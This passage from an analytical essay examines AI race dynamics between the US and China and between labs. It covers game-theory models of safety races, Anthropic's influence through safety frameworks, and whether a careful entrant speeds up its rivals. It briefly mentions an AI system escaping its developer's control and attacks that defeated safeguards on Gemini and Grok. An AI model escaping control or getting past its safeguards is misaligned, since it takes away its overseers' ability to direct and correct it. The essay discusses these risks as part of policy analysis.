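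An American company can refuse at least some of its government's military demands. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic forfeited the contract rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it stayed in business.

Anthropic had set limits on the use of its model, but it knew little about how the military used it. The Future of Life Institute recounts that AI helped select targets in the American campaign against Iran. When interviewers asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A developer in that position can't say much about the value of its model when the government uses it.

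A Chinese developer would probably find it much harder to refuse government demands. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and Chinese companies have less protection from independent courts. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. American officials allege that Alibaba and Z.ai have military ties, but both companies deny it.

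Amodei accepts that democracies could misuse AI too, and he ranks those with strong AI second among the threats, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and of AI companies. Democratic safeguards also depend on leaders needing many people's cooperation, so the calculation about the 20 officials applies to an elected leader too. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rejects mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and wants more than a handful of "fingers on the button" for autonomous weapons.

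The worry about democracies limits what the third claim can support. "Democratic" describes how a country chooses its government today. An AI system that lets a few people keep power without other people's help could change that after the developer has taken the step. The case for a democratic lead therefore depends on the limits on the government that would hold that lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

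Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the written statements both governments then issued. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or before November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI," because Donald Trump prefers that name for the whole technology. The statements commit the two countries to talks but don't limit what any developer may build.

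According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that the technology could threaten humanity.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, after returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

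The principle might require little in practice, since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds is involved in the decision. Amodei's defence of the strike in Iran also relied on a human making the final decision.

Chinese researchers have sounded fairly hopeful about cooperation on AI. After an earlier summit in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects promising. The terms seem to be the main obstacle. Amodei's September plan combined coordination with a ban on selling powerful chips to China, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the plan. Anthropic thinks talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that America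 should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

Both could be partly right. A large lead gives America something to bargain with, but China has little reason to sign an agreement that protects that lead forever. The United States tightened its chip controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting, which gave Beijing new reason to doubt that America was willing to show restraint.

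### From a better side to a faster one

Suppose that all three claims favour the home country, and that a step is worth +4 to the world if the home country takes it first and −6 if the rival does. Suppose also that the home country has a 70% chance of being first without racing and an 85% chance if it races. The table shows how much the benefit of racing depends on its side effects.

| Case | Chance that home is first | Value if home is first | Value if the rival is first | Expected value |
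|---|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | 70% | +4 | −6 | +1.0 |
| Racing with no side effects | 85% | +4 | −6 | +2.5 |
| Racing makes the home developer less careful | 85% | +2 | −6 | +0.8 |
| Racing weakens security, adding a 25% chance of a leak that does 10 units of harm | 85% | +1.5 | −6 | +0.4 |
| The rival speeds up equally | 70% | +4 | −6 | +1.0 |
| The rival speeds up and both become less careful | 70% | +2 | −8 | −1.0 |

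The home country is better than its rival in every row of the table, but racing improves the outcome only when it has none of the three side effects.

Supporters of a democratic lead recognise the first side effect. Anthropic warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and make governments reluctant to regulate. It therefore argues for a bigger lead. A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by speeding up its own developers, but only speeding up directly puts pressure on those developers' safety work. Amodei's position in late 2026 was consistent in this respect, since he wanted American companies to slow down while the government kept chips from China.

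Safety measures may use up little of a country's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, which would leave the advantage at about 9.8-fold. A longer delay would give up more of the lead, but a country six months ahead could wait six weeks and still be more than four months ahead.

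Leaks matter more between countries than between companies, because no developer can yet reliably keep out the strongest state attackers. If the rival country can steal the finished model, the faster country's investment advances both. Distillation has a similar but smaller effect.

The rival's reaction is the hardest part to predict. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect the race to end badly. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then the country that is behind has strong reason to speed up, sabotage its rival or even attack before the rival finishes. If it would not give such an advantage, the case for racing is much weaker.

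In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over this. Both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders won't fight to prevent superintelligence if they regard it as science fiction. War would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, or if a crisis began over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States might lose the race it had encouraged.

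Their third danger, loss of control, undermines the comparison between countries. A government can't command a system that has escaped its developer's control, and such a system serves neither country's values. If the chance of losing control is high whichever country's developer takes the step, it makes little difference which one does, as with careful and careless developers. Tegmark likewise argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that a democratic coalition's strategy of racing ahead is against America's own security interests.

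Whether China would speed up in response is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." If so, an American sprint could do more harm than it would against a rival already moving at full speed, because China would have more room to accelerate. But a shortage of chips limits how much China could accelerate in the next few years, and Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will soon close the gap. For now, that shortage gives the United States some room to slow down without losing its lead, provided its models don't leak.

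## Whether a careful entrant speeds up its rivals or raises their standards

Companies react to each other much as countries do. The earlier examples assumed that a careful entrant would cause 3 units of harm, K, by speeding up its rivals. The actual harm could be greater. But the entrant's example could also improve its rivals' conduct, and each unit of harm avoided that way would cancel one unit of K.

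### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others.

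If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 50% with four teams, 60% with five and 78% with nine. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team figure to 20%. OpenAI's founders, who feared what DeepMind would do if it won, had high enmity in this sense. A developer that feared only its rivals' accidents would have low enmity.

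More teams can also make the race safer. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others', and e = 0.5. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if μ = 1, but lowers it from about 2% to 0.5% if μ = 6. At μ = 6, skill matters so much that only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same preferences, so their model has no especially careful developer. We can add one that always chooses s = 1 and let the others respond. The table shows the results for μ = 1 and e = 1, again assuming that no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

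| Teams in the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 50% |
| Three ordinary | 67% |
| Two ordinary and one careful | 50% |
| One ordinary and one careful | 12% |

Adding a careful team to two ordinary ones changes almost nothing. The careful team wins only about 4% of the time, and the others cut their safety slightly in response, from 0.50 to 0.48. Replacing an ordinary team with a careful one helps a great deal, partly because the remaining rival raises its own safety to 0.82 when its opponent is slower. To make much difference, a careful entrant therefore has to replace an ordinary team or be skilled enough to win despite its precautions.

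### Rivals that fall behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states that learn as they go. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. They face the same risks at the same level of knowledge, so they differ in how much they know but not in how careful they are by nature.

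A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning will gamble on a technology it barely understands. Catching up lets it get the same performance more safely. By this reasoning, a careful developer that pulls ahead could make an able rival more reckless. A rival that is hopelessly behind, or doesn't much mind losing, will tend to wait instead.

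Some experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so both recklessness and restraint might spread. However, these participants had much less at stake than a company does.

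Sharing safety research can also backfire. In Stafford and colleagues' low-enmity example, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, and both wait if it is above about 20%. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the states may already be deploying everything they can.

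### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newer models mostly treat developers as equally careful too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes identical labs that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In its main example, labs put 11% of their computing into making models more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

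Gan assumes that adding labs doesn't change the total danger at a given pace, so risk rises only because labs make each other hurry, which is what K measures. Under this assumption, a fifth lab adds no risk because the other four are already going as fast as they can. K may therefore have been larger for OpenAI, which entered a small field in 2015, than it would be for a company entering today. If each new lab instead brings its own danger, a fifth lab still raises the risk. The percentages are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% for three labs from a worked scenario.

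Higher safety standards don't necessarily slow labs down. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk with three labs from 75% to about 54%, but the labs offset some of the benefit by racing faster.

Models differ on whether one developer's restraint slows the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that adding firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. But according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, their model also implies that rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. This is probably the closest formal support for safety-focused entry, though a public project, unlike a private company, doesn't need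 customers or investors.

In Gan's model, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where N is the number of labs. The threshold is 3 times with three labs and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. A careful developer in a field of five should probably not count on others following it unless they all accept the same rule.

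Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about two profit-seeking firms. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so much depends on what each firm expects of the other.

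Suppose both firms' profits would rise by 20% a year if they both raced, and the risk of disaster while racing is constant. Both firms would be better off pacing if that risk exceeded (1 − g) × 20%, which is 10% a year if g is 0.5 and 5% if g is 0.75. A careful entrant whose research made safety advance faster could therefore give its rivals a reason to slow down, the opposite of the danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Either firm might still cheat, and Fudenberg and Koh find that cheating is more tempting the longer a firm can hide its internal progress.

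Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion by assuming that a rival will deploy if the first developer waits. Both would suffer a catastrophe whoever caused it, so if they are equally likely to cause one, its size doesn't affect either one's incentive to go first. Warnings from a careful entrant would then achieve little, but sharing the prize could help. In the earlier example, where two equally safe developers would each deploy for a prize above 25, promising the runner-up a quarter of the prize would raise that threshold to 50.

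K could even be negative in some markets. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay entry to learn from a rival's experiments. Frontier developers don't seem to do this now.

### What other companies copied

Anthropic's best claim to have raised standards is its safety framework. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. They also say these frameworks were a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

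The idea did not have to come from a frontier company. METR, which evaluates models but does not build them, developed it in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025. But someone had to adopt it first, and an AI developer could show that it was workable. In Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions, officials care enormously about whether a practice would slow the industry, and it is much easier to require something developers already do.

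Another developer might have filled that role somewhat later. Governments were also pushing for such frameworks at the Seoul summit. Anthropic therefore probably made frameworks spread sooner and influenced their content, but something like them would very likely exist without it.

The practice of having a policy spread more than anything else. Karnofsky thinks regulation has not come close to requiring ambitious protections or pauses. Most frameworks scored poorly in the 2025 ratings, and FAR.AI's cheap attacks on Gemini and Grok suggest that safeguards have spread less well than policies. Anthropic's influence can also lower standards if other companies copy its later weakening of its promises.

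A more recent agreement is better evidence of shared standards, but not of a slower race. Gan notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

### What made other companies hurry

The clearest case of a release that hurried a rival is the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT by OpenAI, a company founded partly for the sake of safety. Within weeks, Google reportedly declared a "code red," and it announced its own chatbot the following February. Anthropic, another safety-minded developer, was still keeping its first Claude model from the public, but its restraint did not prevent the rush.

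A new company can also bring in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue pays for computing, so this growth speeds up development.

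OpenAI kept growing very fast as Anthropic grew, which suggests that much of Anthropic's revenue was new to the industry rather than taken from OpenAI. But OpenAI might have grown even faster without a strong competitor, and some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought from Google. It is also uncertain whether extra revenue makes AI more dangerous. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can also make that AI safer when the market has few firms.

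In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

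METR's estimate concerns Anthropic's pace rather than its rivals', so it doesn't measure K, but it does suggest how K could grow. At double speed, Anthropic makes what used to be a year's progress in six months, so a rival still moving at the old pace would fall six months further behind in that time. That rival would have a strong reason to automate its own research quickly, perhaps with fewer precautions.

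### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. People who describe AI development as an arms race assume that each side gains by racing. If an unsafe AI would also destroy whoever built it, a developer may do better to hold back even if others don't. Grace also pointed out that societies have slowed or abandoned many technologies despite their apparent economic value, including some kinds of human genetic research.

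One argument against entry is that a safety-minded company that joins the race adds its money, talent and reputation to the development that needs slowing, and makes racing look respectable. Later critics make the same complaint about Anthropic, especially when its leaders warn that the race is dangerous while arguing that America must stay ahead in it.

One reply to Grace is that most people building AI think the danger is much smaller, so they won't see racing as self-destructive. Karnofsky doesn't think AI companies are currently in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would stop if it could trust the others to stop too, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, careful people who stay out can't rely on persuasion alone.

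But his point defends staying at the frontier better than it defends having joined it. Those rivals may be so close, so well funded and so eager partly because earlier entrants showed what was possible. Amodei argues that Anthropic's influence on other companies is worth the acceleration. The frameworks are real evidence of that influence, and they might well justify the acceleration if Anthropic brought very dangerous systems forward by only a few weeks, but they would be a modest benefit if it brought them forward by a year.

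### Evidence that could narrow the answer

Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without OpenAI or Anthropic. Comparing the years before and after each company entered would be misleading, because a field that is already speeding up attracts founders and investors. Cheaper computing and better methods would have made progress faster anyway. The same problem affects the frameworks, since public concern about AI in 2023 may have encouraged both Anthropic and its rivals to adopt them.

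The timing of releases is weak evidence that rivals are reacting to Anthropic, because coincidences are common. Suppose four rivals each release six models a year at random times. About 60% of the time, at least one of them will release a model in the two weeks after an Anthropic launch purely by chance. Even a rival that is reacting may only bring forward the announcement of a model it has already finished. Records of when it started training the model, how long it planned to test it and how long it actually did would be far more informative.

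Internal documents sometimes give direct evidence of one company reacting to another. The emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, for example, record the bidding war for OpenAI's first staff. But they mostly concern OpenAI's early years, and lawyers choose documents to win a case. The most useful evidence that an entrant speeds up its rivals would be a memo showing that a company cut its testing or increased its computing budget because of a named rival. A memo showing that it added a safeguard because Anthropic had one would be evidence that an entrant raises its rivals' standards.

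Interruptions to a leader's work could also show how rivals respond. The American export order in June 2026 took Anthropic's best models off the market for reasons unrelated to its rivals' plans. It lasted only a few weeks, too short to change how rivals trained their models, but it could have changed when they released them. Anthropic's training delay, which began in November, is a longer test, but its results are harder to interpret because the company chose the timing and was urging everyone else to slow down too. Its example is probably working if rivals now take longer over their own testing, but its restraint has given them an opening if they bring their releases forward.
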